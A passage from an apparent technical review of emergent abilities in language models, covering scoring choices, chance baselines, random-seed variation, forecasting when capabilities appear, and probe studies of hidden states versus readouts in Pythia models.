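Accuracy and the probability of the correct option both stayed at chance until the loss crossed the threshold, then improved. The Brier score started improving earlier but didn't beat its baseline of 0.75 until the threshold. Before then, the models had become less confident in arbitrary answers without getting better at finding the right one. Without the baseline, a plot of the Brier score would seem to show steady progress throughout.

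Du and colleagues use the same argument against Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's finding that jumps in the scores of Google's LaMDA disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that the published figures were divided by the number of options, because one small model's score would otherwise be implausibly good. If so, the chance level is 0.25 for two options, 0.1875 for four and 0.16 for five, and only the largest LaMDA model beats it. Even if this guess is right, one model doing better than chance cannot show whether the improvement was sudden.

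### What remains open about the threshold

Du and colleagues tested continuous scores on only two of the four benchmarks with a threshold. They scored both versions of GSM8K by exact match, so the scoring rule could still be causing the plateau there.

A plateau at chance is also hard to distinguish from very slow improvement. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the standard error at 25% accuracy is about 0.4 percentage points. C-Eval has 1,346 questions, and its standard error is about 1.2 points. A model whose true accuracy had risen from 25% to 25.5% would score much like one that was guessing.

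Evidence from other model families is limited. Du and colleagues read results for Meta's LLaMA models off published graphs and found that most points again fell on a single curve, except early in the training of the largest model. Pythia's checkpoints also followed a single curve. But the LLaMA graphs don't cover MMLU or GSM8K, and the largest Pythia model never got above chance on them, so neither family's results could be used to test the threshold. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) offers some support from a toy task in which models had to resume a sequence from earlier in the prompt. Larger models learned this from fewer training examples, but most sizes learned it at nearly the same loss. The smallest model learned one of the skills involved at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

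A loss of 2.2 has no fixed meaning outside Du and colleagues' set-up, because the number depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens. The loss axis also compresses late training. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove halves with every tenfold increase in text. An improvement that spans one halving then looks quick on the loss axis but takes ten times as much text. Switching the axis between loss and amount of text changes how steep the rise looks, but a flat stretch stays flat.

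Two models can also have nearly the same loss but different abilities. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to teach it new languages. One version was trained only on text in the new language, while the other's training text also included 20% English. Their losses in the new language were almost identical, but their accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the version trained with English gained eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar jump. Training without English had destroyed most of the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

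Berti and colleagues think this contradicts Du and colleagues, but the original claim covered only models trained on the same text. The experiment does show why that condition matters. The loss is an average over text, so it may not reflect what a model has gained or lost elsewhere.

Later authors drew opposite conclusions from the threshold. Berti and colleagues cite it as evidence that emergent abilities are more than an artefact of scoring. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) says it strengthens the sceptics' case, because abilities follow the loss more closely than the number of parameters. The two readings are compatible if they concern different claims. An ability may really be absent until some point in learning, even if there is no special model size at which it appears.

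### Why the wrong options matter

A multiple-choice question can have more than one continuous score, and one can jump while another doesn't. Suppose a model gives each of the letters A, B, C and D a probability of 0.01 and spreads the rest over other tokens. After more training, it gives each letter 0.2. The probability of the correct answer has risen twentyfold, but its share of the total probability on the four letters is still 25%, because the model has only learned that a letter should come next.

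Du and colleagues object to the score used in an earlier study by Xia and colleagues because it ignores wrong answers. The study found that the probability of correct answers improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. But wrong answers were also becoming more probable, and the two probabilities diverged only near the end of training. A score that ignores wrong answers is unsuitable for measuring whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, even if the score improves smoothly.

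The smooth score is easier to forecast, however. In their study of multiple-choice benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct one of four options. If it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Even with a perfect forecast of the 0.4, we could not predict whether the model would answer correctly, because only a probability above 0.5 guarantees a correct answer.

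Forecasting the average probability of the wrong options doesn't help much either, because accuracy depends on the strongest wrong option on each question. Moving probability from a weak wrong option to a strong one can change the answer while leaving the average the same. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options both tend to rise as computation increases, but that for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. They suggest forecasting every wrong option on every question separately, but had not shown that this works.

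Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of continuous score on 56 open models. On BIG-Bench's arithmetic task, a score based on the correct option's share rose sharply at a certain amount of computation, but a score based on its raw probability did not, so whether there is a jump depends on the choice of score. On MMLU, both scores stayed flat and then rose sharply. The share also tracked accuracy better on all the tasks they compared.

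### Easy and hard questions in one average

Wu and Lo's main finding is that a flat average can conceal movement in opposite directions. They sorted MMLU's questions into ten groups by difficulty and plotted each group against training computation. On the hardest questions, performance first fell and then rose. On the easiest ones, it rose, fell and then rose again. An invented example with two equally large groups shows the effect on the average:

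| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Second | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Third | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Largest | 60% | 44% | 52% |

Both groups changed at every step, although the average suggests that nothing happened until the largest model. Zhao therefore recommends separating questions by difficulty before claiming that an ability emerged.

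Wu and Lo suggest that models learn to follow a distraction in hard questions before they learn to ignore it. One MMLU question asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of any option, and gave 0.29 to an option that would be correct without the word "doesn't". For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a pattern in which a neural network's error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. They did not test either explanation directly.

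Wu and Lo's definition of difficulty leaves room for another explanation. They counted a question as easy if models below the emergence threshold had done well on it, and they used those same models to plot the trends. Suppose that very small models spread their probability widely, slightly larger ones become confident in arbitrary options, and even larger ones lose that confidence. Then, even if no model had learned any answers, questions on which the arbitrary choice happened to be right would be in the easy group, and their scores would rise and then fall as models got larger. The other questions would be in the hard group and show the reverse.

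Some of Wu and Lo's examples fit this pattern. Pythia with 160 million parameters assigned a probability of 0.82 to a wrong option on a hard question about impact craters, and 0.71 to the correct option on an easy question about cacao. Pythia with 1 billion parameters assigned no option more than 0.36 on either question. Three benchmarks without a plateau did not show the opposing trends, so sorting alone does not always create them. But small models already did better than chance on such tasks, which leaves less room for arbitrary confidence. Measuring difficulty with a separate set of models would be a better check.

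Wu and Lo also used the pattern for forecasting, with a method called Slice-and-Sandwich. They fitted one curve to the easy third of the questions and another to the hard third, using only models below the threshold, then averaged the two curves and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this predicted the coming rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. However, they had located the threshold by eye from the full results, which makes the forecast less impressive. The outcome also depended on the type of curve, and some of the more flexible ones they tried forecast badly.

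### Jumps inside a smooth curve

Averaging can also remove jumps. If a model learns 100 skills, each in a single step but at evenly spaced times, its average score rises in what looks like a straight line. The pre-training loss is an average over many kinds of text, so its smoothness is weak evidence of how a model learns any particular thing.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such hidden jumps in a small, 9-million-parameter model they trained to add three-digit numbers. They recorded the loss on each of 5,000 answer tokens every 20 steps, then used an algorithm to group tokens whose loss curves had similar shapes. The groups largely matched positions in the answer, such as the thousands digit, but did not reveal the skill of carrying a 1 to the next column. Even in the group with the most carries, only 51% of the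 tokens involved one.

One token can depend on several skills, so Kangaslahti and colleagues also split each token's loss. Training moves the model's parameters a little at every step, and one can break this movement down into separate directions. For a small step, the change in loss due to movement along a direction b is approximately

(slope of the loss along b) × (distance moved along b),

plus a correction for the curvature of the loss. Adding up these changes over training gives a separate curve for each token and direction. The researchers chose directions in which the loss curved most strongly, adding a new one every 200 steps. Their name for the method is POLCA.

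Grouping these curves isolated carrying. In the best group, 97% of the tokens involved a carry, although the algorithm had no information about carries. About 36% of the groups had a "hidden breakthrough", the researchers' term for one that began after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. Grouping by ordinary loss found no hidden breakthroughs. In a second model, which had 40 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia, the method found groups that matched grammatical patterns, such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

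The evidence that these groups correspond to skills is stronger than the evidence that the skills arrived suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve's improvement accelerates most. Every curve has such a moment, even a gradual one, so the 36% counts late accelerations, whether or not they were sharp. The plotted curves do show some abrupt changes. The method also needs very frequent checkpoints, and nobody has yet shown that it works on large models.

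In a more controlled experiment, summarised by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how much of the biographical information models learned. Below a certain share of biographies, a model learned almost none of it, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, the amount learned rose sharply. Model size had a similar threshold. Both transitions remained when the researchers measured loss on held-out text, which is a continuous score. They explain this by limited capacity: training devotes a model's capacity to whatever reduces the loss most, and rare facts become worth storing only once the model is large enough or the facts are common enough. A smooth change in size can therefore cause a sharp change in what the model learns.

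*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time during training. These are statistics about language, not tests of ability, so they suggest a reorganisation but don't show what the model could do that it couldn't do before.

In the largest survey, however, Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, according to Berti and colleagues. They analysed 1,186 models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Accuracy was the usual measure on these benchmarks, so an all-or-nothing score evidently doesn't always produce a jump. But pooling thousands of models can hide jumps, just as pooling skills can. If each model family improved suddenly at a different size, the combined curve would still be gradual.

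### When every step has to succeed

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues on the blog Windows on Theory that both sides of the dispute can be right, because a task that needs many correct steps can become feasible abruptly while each step improves smoothly. With 100 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99.9% increases the chance of completing the task from 0.6% to 90%.

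This convincingly explains how usefulness can jump, but where the jump occurs depends on how people use the model. If a checker catches each failed step and the model gets one more try, a 95% success rate per step becomes 99.75%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 78%. The same model would then cross a 50% pass mark without further training.

The argument also doesn't easily explain the MMLU plateau, since each answer there is a single letter. It would apply only if the model had to get several internal steps right, such as recalling a fact and comparing it with each option. That may be true, but Du and colleagues' scores cannot show it.

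Barak's own research on a simpler task shows why a continuous score may not settle the question. He and his colleagues trained networks to decide whether certain positions in a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The error rate dropped abruptly, and so did the loss, even though the loss is continuous. Inside the network, the weights attached to the relevant positions changed gradually.

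Barak adds that people often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable ones, particularly before anyone has solved it. They might then forecast a future model's loss exactly and still not know which tasks it could do that a model with a tenth of the computation could not. For school math, forecasters can avoid this problem by giving weaker models part of a worked solution, but someone has to work out that solution first.

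## Would the same training, run again, give the same date?

Training is expensive, so most graphs of ability against model size show one model at each size. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters fails a test and one with 3 billion passes it. Size may explain the difference, but so may an unlucky seed for the smaller model or a lucky one for the larger. Adding questions to the test cannot distinguish these explanations, so more training runs are needed.

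Using the same seed number at both sizes doesn't help either, because one seed produces unrelated starting values in models of different sizes (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*).

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, changing the random seed or the order of the text can change benchmark accuracy by 2% to 4%. A 2% gain between two single runs may therefore be luck. The same variation can hide a real gain, as it did when Allen-Zhu tested Canon layers, a small addition to a network that mixes information from neighbouring tokens. Their benefit at this scale was generally smaller than the variation between seeds. A later part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), used better data and at least ten times as much text, and every matched comparison of standard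 models then favoured Canon layers.

Averages over many tests vary less between runs than scores on single tests. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three 3-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seeds had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. But two models can have similar averages even if only one of them has a particular ability.

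### Two clusters of runs

Zhao and colleagues trained small models of several sizes on two tasks, changing only the seed among models of the same size. In the first task, a model received two numbers and had to count from one to the other. They used 250 seeds per size, training on sequences of length up to 30 and testing on lengths up to 60. The second task was addition, with 200 seeds per size and a maximum length of 35 in training and 40 in the test.

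At many sizes, the addition models formed two clusters, one with low accuracy and one with high. The shape of a curve with one run per size therefore depends on which cluster each run falls into. On the counting task, the curve for seed 93 jumps suddenly, while the curve for seed 205 rises almost in a straight line. These are the most extreme of the 250 curves, but the training data and settings were the same for both.

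Zhao and colleagues counted an addition run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 20%. Across all seeds, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose smoothly as the models grew, even where the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success.

The smallest models all failed, and highly successful runs suddenly appeared in the distribution once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs did not succeed until the models were larger still, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the size the task requires.

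### Mean, median and single runs

An invented example shows how much the summary matters. Suppose that every run scores either 5% or 95%, and that the chance of success, q, rises from 10% to 90% over six model sizes. The mean score at each size is

(1 − q) × 5% + q × 95%.

| Model size | Chance of success | Mean score | Median score | Chance that the first success in a single series comes here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
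| 1 (smallest) | 10% | 14% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 23% | 5% | 18% |
| 3 | 40% | 41% | 5% | 29% |
| 4 | 60% | 59% | 95% | 26% |
| 5 | 80% | 77% | 95% | 14% |
| 6 (largest) | 90% | 86% | 95% | 3% |

The mean rises smoothly from 14% to 86%, while the median jumps from 5% to 95% between the third and fourth sizes. The last column gives the probability that a researcher who trains one model per size would see the first success at that size, and so date the ability to it. For the third size, the first two models must fail and the third succeed, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 29%. About half of such researchers would see a single clean jump, at a size that depends on luck. Nearly all the others would see one model succeed and a larger one fail.

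Averaging over seeds is therefore a choice of reference frame. Each model at the third size scores either 5% or 95%, so the mean of 41% describes none of them, but it is the right figure for judging how well the training recipe does on average. A company that trains its largest model only once needs the chance of success instead. Someone worried about a dangerous ability may want the smallest size at which any run succeeds, which is the first size in this example.

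The mean also takes many runs to estimate. At the third size, its standard error is about 14 percentage points with ten runs and about 3 with 200.

An accurate mean can still mislead readers about what larger models do. As Zhao and colleagues widened the models, mean accuracy on the counting task fell and then recovered. The successful runs kept improving throughout, but the mean fell at first because fewer runs succeeded.

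### Whether the scoring rule creates the clusters

To check whether exact-match scoring had created the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models with a continuous measure. They took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged these values over the test. The clusters remained. But one bad token still determines the score for a whole answer, so their two language experiments are a better check.

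In the first, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an open model with 500 million parameters, gave its last attention layer and its readout new random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They ran 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored near 0%. With 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and another reached at least 25%, the chance level. With more than 20%, all the models scored around or above chance. A version with 1.5 billion parameters did so consistently with 10%.

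In the second experiment, models learned from scratch to turn statements into questions. "The dog that can't swim can run" should become "Can the dog that can't swim run?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb would begin with "Can't". The training questions fitted both the correct rule and this one, and the test used sentences for which the two rules give different questions. With three layers, the 80 runs formed one cluster around 70% accuracy. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

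In both experiments, the loss on the test also formed separate clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak. On MMLU, the loss showed clusters among low-scoring models that were not visible in accuracy. The loss on the general training text, however, had a single smooth peak. Changing the scale of a score can create or merge peaks even when it preserves the models' order, but here the split appeared under two quite different scores.

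These results are a problem for both sides of the dispute over emergence. A continuous score did not make a single run's outcome predictable from its size, as sceptics might have hoped it would. There was also no single size at which the ability became available to every run.

But the clusters do not always separate models that have an ability from models that lack it. In the MMLU experiment, a score near 0% is worse than guessing and means the model had not learned to answer in the required format. The models that scored 0% on questions had consistently learned the wrong rule. The MMLU runs also shared most of their starting values, so they cannot show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the whole training.

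Averaging over seeds does not always produce a smooth curve either. Zhao and colleagues raised the share of training sentences that favour the correct grammatical rule, and the mean over 80 seeds jumped from near 0% to about 80% when that share reached 10%.

### What changes inside a model when an ability arrives

In the Pythia models, the training step at which an ability appeared also varied by seed. Baherwani and colleagues traced this variation to attention patterns, which are the weights an attention head gives to every earlier token when processing each token.

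Researchers tested ten models at each of five sizes on four simple tasks: copying a string, completing a word that had appeared before, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something. They counted an ability as having emerged once the correct token was the model's most probable next token. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters, learned to copy the string, and larger models tended to learn it earlier.

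The probability of the correct token, a continuous score, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues ran the same prompt through the checkpoint just before the jump, but gave selected heads the attention patterns they had at the checkpoint just after it. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the relevant tokens, but its attention heads had not yet learned to pick them out. In the copying task, one of the heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the position in the original string that the model needed to copy from.

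They suggest that such patterns are hard to find when only a few tokens matter in a long text. To test this, they trained small models to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With 512 cells per row, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed the models' attention towards the right cells, the models learned almost at once. Models with more attention heads also did better, perhaps because each head gives the model another chance to find the pattern. This would explain why larger models learn earlier and more reliably, but the evidence comes from artificial tasks.

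The Pythia results have limits too. All the models have fewer than 1 billion parameters, and neighbouring checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, so a rise that looks instantaneous could have taken hundreds of steps. Each task also consisted of a single prompt, because the date varied between prompts even within one model. So the date of "copying" in these models depends on the prompt as well as the seed.

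### Some dates barely depend on the seed

Other work on Pythia found much more regular timing. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, searched nine seeds of each of four model sizes for heads that attend to the previous token. These heads typically appeared between steps 512 and 2,000, slightly earlier in larger models. Their position in the network varied more. Feature dictionaries, which are learned sets of directions in a model's internal vectors, can also differ by seed.

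Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for the date of another component. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever followed it. If each training step uses B passages of C tokens, the formula puts the arrival of these heads at step

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

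The formula omits the number of parameters because it made no significant difference. Predicted and observed dates had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. For six combinations of B and C, Aoyama and colleagues also trained models with three seeds, and the dates differed little between seeds.

The choice of axis matters even without random variation between runs. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula puts the arrival of induction heads at about step 2,800 for 16 passages per step and about step 1,300 for 128. By those steps, the first model has processed about 46 million tokens and the second about 170 million, so the larger batch makes induction heads arrive earlier in steps but later in tokens.

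Seeds seem to matter most when a model is only just able to learn something. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. It compares five seeds for each of ten training set-ups. The standard deviation of the date was typically 8% of its mean, but it reached 18% in a set-up where chance could decide whether the network made the transition within the 150,000 steps allowed. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues' addition models all failed at the smallest size and split into clusters only at larger ones.

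Runs with similar average scores can also differ greatly in their individual answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which produced the extra Pythia seeds, found that accuracy and the phases of training were largely consistent across 50 runs. The only two outliers were 410-million-parameter models with sudden spikes in the loss. Even so, models of the same size often chose different answers to the same question. Their agreement was about 0.5, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each seed changed both the starting values and the order of the training text, so these runs cannot show which of the two was responsible.

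Larger models may be less sensitive to the seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The predictions first became more similar, then moved apart. Later in training they slowly became more similar again, except in small models, and this happened faster in larger models. The comparison used ordinary text, and rare abilities may behave differently.

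### Forecasting the date for a single run

Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives the same date for every seed of a set-up. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Levi Howe tried to predict each run's date separately. Howe trained 30 small two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the seed, and recorded when each one learned to continue a repeated sequence. The dates ranged from step 5,650 to step 7,400.

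The early signal was the formation of a previous-token head, a component that induction heads rely on. Howe regularly measured how strongly the heads in the first layer attended to the previous token, and set an alarm to trigger when the highest score reached 0.10. The alarm typically came 975 steps before the ability, and the order of the alarms closely matched the order in which the runs acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The best threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice.

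Under Howe's first rule, the ability would arrive 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This held for 19 of 20 new runs. Ten of the 20 used a wider model and less repetition in the text, and the other ten used a different artificial language. Howe then halved the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and the delay became about 2.3 times as long. Halving the number of passages per step had almost the same effect.

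The ratio between the two dates was more stable. Across 80 runs, the ability typically arrived at 1.19 times the step of the alarm, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times that step. An alarm at step 5,000 gives a forecast of step 5,550 to step 6,800. Howe set this interval before testing it on five runs with a new learning rate, and the ability arrived within it in all five.

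Five runs are a weak test of the interval. If it captured only 70% of runs, all five would still fall inside it about 17% of the time. The interval is also wide. Its upper end is 1.23 times its lower end, while the latest of the original 30 dates was only 1.31 times the earliest. For a set-up that someone has already run many times, the range of past dates would be almost as informative as the proportional interval. The interval is more useful for a new set-up, which has no past dates.

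A forecast also needs to avoid false alarms. Howe tested this on runs in which the ability could not develop, either because the text contained no repetition or because the model had only one layer. The alarm never went off in the first 15 runs. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where the ability could not form.

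The fix was to require two signs at the same evaluation: the previous-token head and a slight improvement at continuing repeated text. This combined signal gave no false alarms in those ten runs. In the runs that acquired the ability, the signal typically appeared 1,900 steps before it. Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs overall, provided that the signal suits the language. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

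Howe acknowledges that the method is hard to use on frontier models. It requires a known internal component that forms before the ability, and nobody has identified one for most of the abilities that worry developers. Developers also train a frontier model only once, so they have no repeated runs from which to calculate an interval and no blocked runs on which to count false alarms. Howe argues that they could create blocked runs by removing the training data that an ability depends on. Any change to the training recipe that alters the timing would require new checks.

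We cannot yet tell from public checkpoints whether a capability would emerge at the same point if the same training were run again. Howe examined five series of Pythia checkpoints, and the ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared at the same checkpoint in all of them, after about 2.1 billion tokens.

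## Can a model encode something before its outputs show it?

Most of the dates discussed so far come from a model's outputs, meaning its answers or the probabilities it gives to them. But the model has to encode the information behind an answer first, and it may do so some time before its answers improve.

A language model produces an output in two stages. Its layers turn the text so far into a vector of numbers, the hidden state h. A final matrix, the readout, then turns h into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The readout has one row w for each token, and the token's logit is the dot product h · w, which is the sum of each number in h times the matching number in w. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Both stages start from random values, so training has to shape the readout as well as the hidden states.

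Researchers can bypass the readout with a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states. To study whether a model distinguishes singular from plural subjects, for example, they collect its hidden states for many sentences, label each one "singular" or "plural", and train the probe to predict the label, leaving the model unchanged. They test the probe on other sentences. If the probe succeeds at a checkpoint where the model's outputs are at chance, the hidden states contain information that the outputs do not yet show.

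### Progress during grokking

Early evidence of such a gap came from grokking, the long delay between memorising training examples and getting new ones right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add numbers from 0 to 112 on a "clock" with 113 positions, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low until around the 10,000th pass through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

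Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network does the addition. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, so that the sum wraps around automatically. It does this at five different frequencies k, and the logit for a candidate answer c is approximately a weighted sum of the terms

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113).

Every term is largest when c is the correct answer, and for other answers the terms largely cancel. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. This is good causal evidence that the network relies on those five frequencies.

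The researchers then measured the loss throughout training, once with only the five frequencies left in and once with only those frequencies removed. Both measures changed gradually before test accuracy jumped. The method for adding had been forming during the plateau, alongside the memorised answers. The jump came later, as weight decay, a training rule that keeps parameters small, removed the memorised answers. A follow-up, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), describes those answers as noise that had been drowning out the general method.

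Nanda and colleagues derived these measures from the finished network, so the measures explain the jump better than they would have predicted it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings have produced different circuits for the same task, so a measure designed for one run may not suit another. Language models also train on far more varied data, usually with few repetitions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the numerical findings from grokking have not been shown to apply to large-scale training.

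### Three sources of a change in a logit

Probes don't require a full account of the mechanism, so researchers can use them on ordinary language models. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used probes to examine whether the time when an ability appears reflects changes in the hidden states or in the readout.

Suppose that between two checkpoints the hidden state changes from h to h + Δh, and a token's readout row from w to w + Δw. The new logit is (h + Δh) · (w + Δw). Multiplying this out and subtracting the old logit, h · w, gives

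change in logit = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw.

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state, the second from the change in the readout, and the third from both changing together. From the logits alone, we can measure only the sum of the three terms.

Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is", and one number in its hidden state is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. At first, the readout rows for "are" and "is" have the same weight on that number, so it doesn't affect which verb gets the higher logit. A probe could correctly classify every subject as singular or plural while the model's choice of verb stayed at chance.

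Later in training, the number grows to +3 or −3, and the row for "are" now gives it a weight 2 higher than the row for "is" does. For plural subjects, the lead of "are" over "is" has grown from 0 to 3 × 2 = 6. The hidden-state term is 2 × 0 = 0, the readout term is 1 × 2 = 2, and the joint term is 2 × 2 = 4. The hidden state's growth contributed to the lead even though its term is zero. Measured against the later readout, that growth accounts for 4 of the 6. How much credit each part gets therefore depends on which checkpoint is the reference.

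A continuous score does not solve this problem, because the probability of the correct answer also depends on the readout. Either part of the model could cause a smooth rise or a jump in that probability.

### Subject number in Pythia

He and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Their simplest test had 320 prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", half with singular subjects and half with plural ones. They counted an output as correct if the right verb had a higher logit than the wrong one, which would happen half the time by chance.

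In the larger model, a probe identified the subject's number with 93% accuracy at step 512, close to its ceiling, while the outputs were at 50%. The same gap appeared in harder agreement tasks, but not in a test of pronouns such as "herself" and "himself":

| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Outputs, step 512 | Outputs, step 2,000 | Outputs, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
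| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% | 97% |
| 6.9B, pronouns | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% | 79% |

The gap on the simple prompts may have been short. The next checkpoint after step 512 is step 1,000, and the outputs had improved by then. The improvement could have started at step 520 or at step 990. The evidence that the information came first is therefore much stronger than any estimate of the gap's length.

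For some tasks, the outputs were still less accurate than the probe at the end of training. On sentences like "The author that admires the senators", a probe on the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still perfect, while the outputs were right 75% of the time. Even that figure depends on a scoring rule that compares only two verb forms. The correct form was never the model's most probable next token, so by the stricter test of whether the model would produce the right verb, the ability had not emerged.

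### Reading old hidden states with a new readout

A probe shows that information is present in a model's hidden states, but not whether a better readout would have expressed it in the output. To test this, He and colleagues fed the hidden states from one checkpoint to the readout of another. Since the hidden states stay fixed, any change in the output comes from the readout.

Swapping readouts did not close the gap on the agreement test. The researchers applied readouts from many intermediate checkpoints to the step-512 hidden states of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and even the best performed at chance. This limits how much of the delay a slow readout can explain. The hidden states contained the information, but apparently not yet in a form that any of those readouts could use, so the hidden states probably had to change too.

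Swapping in a readout from later in training made more difference to general next-token prediction. He and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text in nine languages. Using the readout from step 1,000 lowered the average loss by 1.50 on hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 on those from step 512. They conclude that the readout lags behind the hidden states early in training.

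But the lag was small for English. The best available readout lowered the English loss by only 0.05 at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512, and the readout from step 1,000 raised it by 0.73 at step 256. Pythia trained mostly on English, but English made up only 2.3% of the test predictions, so the large average gain mainly reflects languages that Pythia had rarely seen.

### The alignment test

He and colleagues demonstrate another weakness of swaps with their most striking example. At step 1,000, the 1-billion-parameter model got 80.0% of the simple agreement prompts right. Feeding the same hidden states to the final readout raised this to 92.5%. This result is not enough to conclude that the model already "knew" the answers to 92.5% of the prompts.

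But the final readout developed alongside the final hidden states, and the directions in which a model stores information can shift during training. Suppose a model stores the subject's number along one axis at step 1,000 and along another at the end. The final readout would then read along the wrong axis in the early hidden states, even if both checkpoints contained the same information. A rotation can compensate for such a shift. He and colleagues rotated the final readout as a whole, keeping the angles between its rows unchanged, to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible.

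The final readout's gain depended on how it was oriented relative to the early hidden states. After the rotation, accuracy fell to 56.6%, below the original 80.0%. If the gain had come from learning better relations between words, it should have survived the rotation.

The gain may still be real. Learning to read a hidden state partly means turning the rows towards the directions that carry the information, and the rotation may have undone some of that learning. But the accuracy of a swapped readout was 92.5% in one coordinate frame and 56.6% in another, so it is not a neutral measure of what a hidden state contains. The next-token results held up better. The best readout for the early hidden states stayed the same after a similar rotation.

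Two models with identical outputs can give different results when their readouts are replaced with one from another checkpoint. Doubling one coordinate of every hidden state and halving the matching column of the readout leaves all the logits unchanged. With a readout from another checkpoint, however, that coordinate would contribute twice as much to the logits as it did before the doubling.

### Changing only the readout's learning rate

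Swaps rearrange parts of trained models. For more direct evidence that the readout affects the timing, He and colleagues trained small, 31-million-parameter models from the same starting values on the same 10 billion tokens. Three of the runs differed only in the readout's learning rate.

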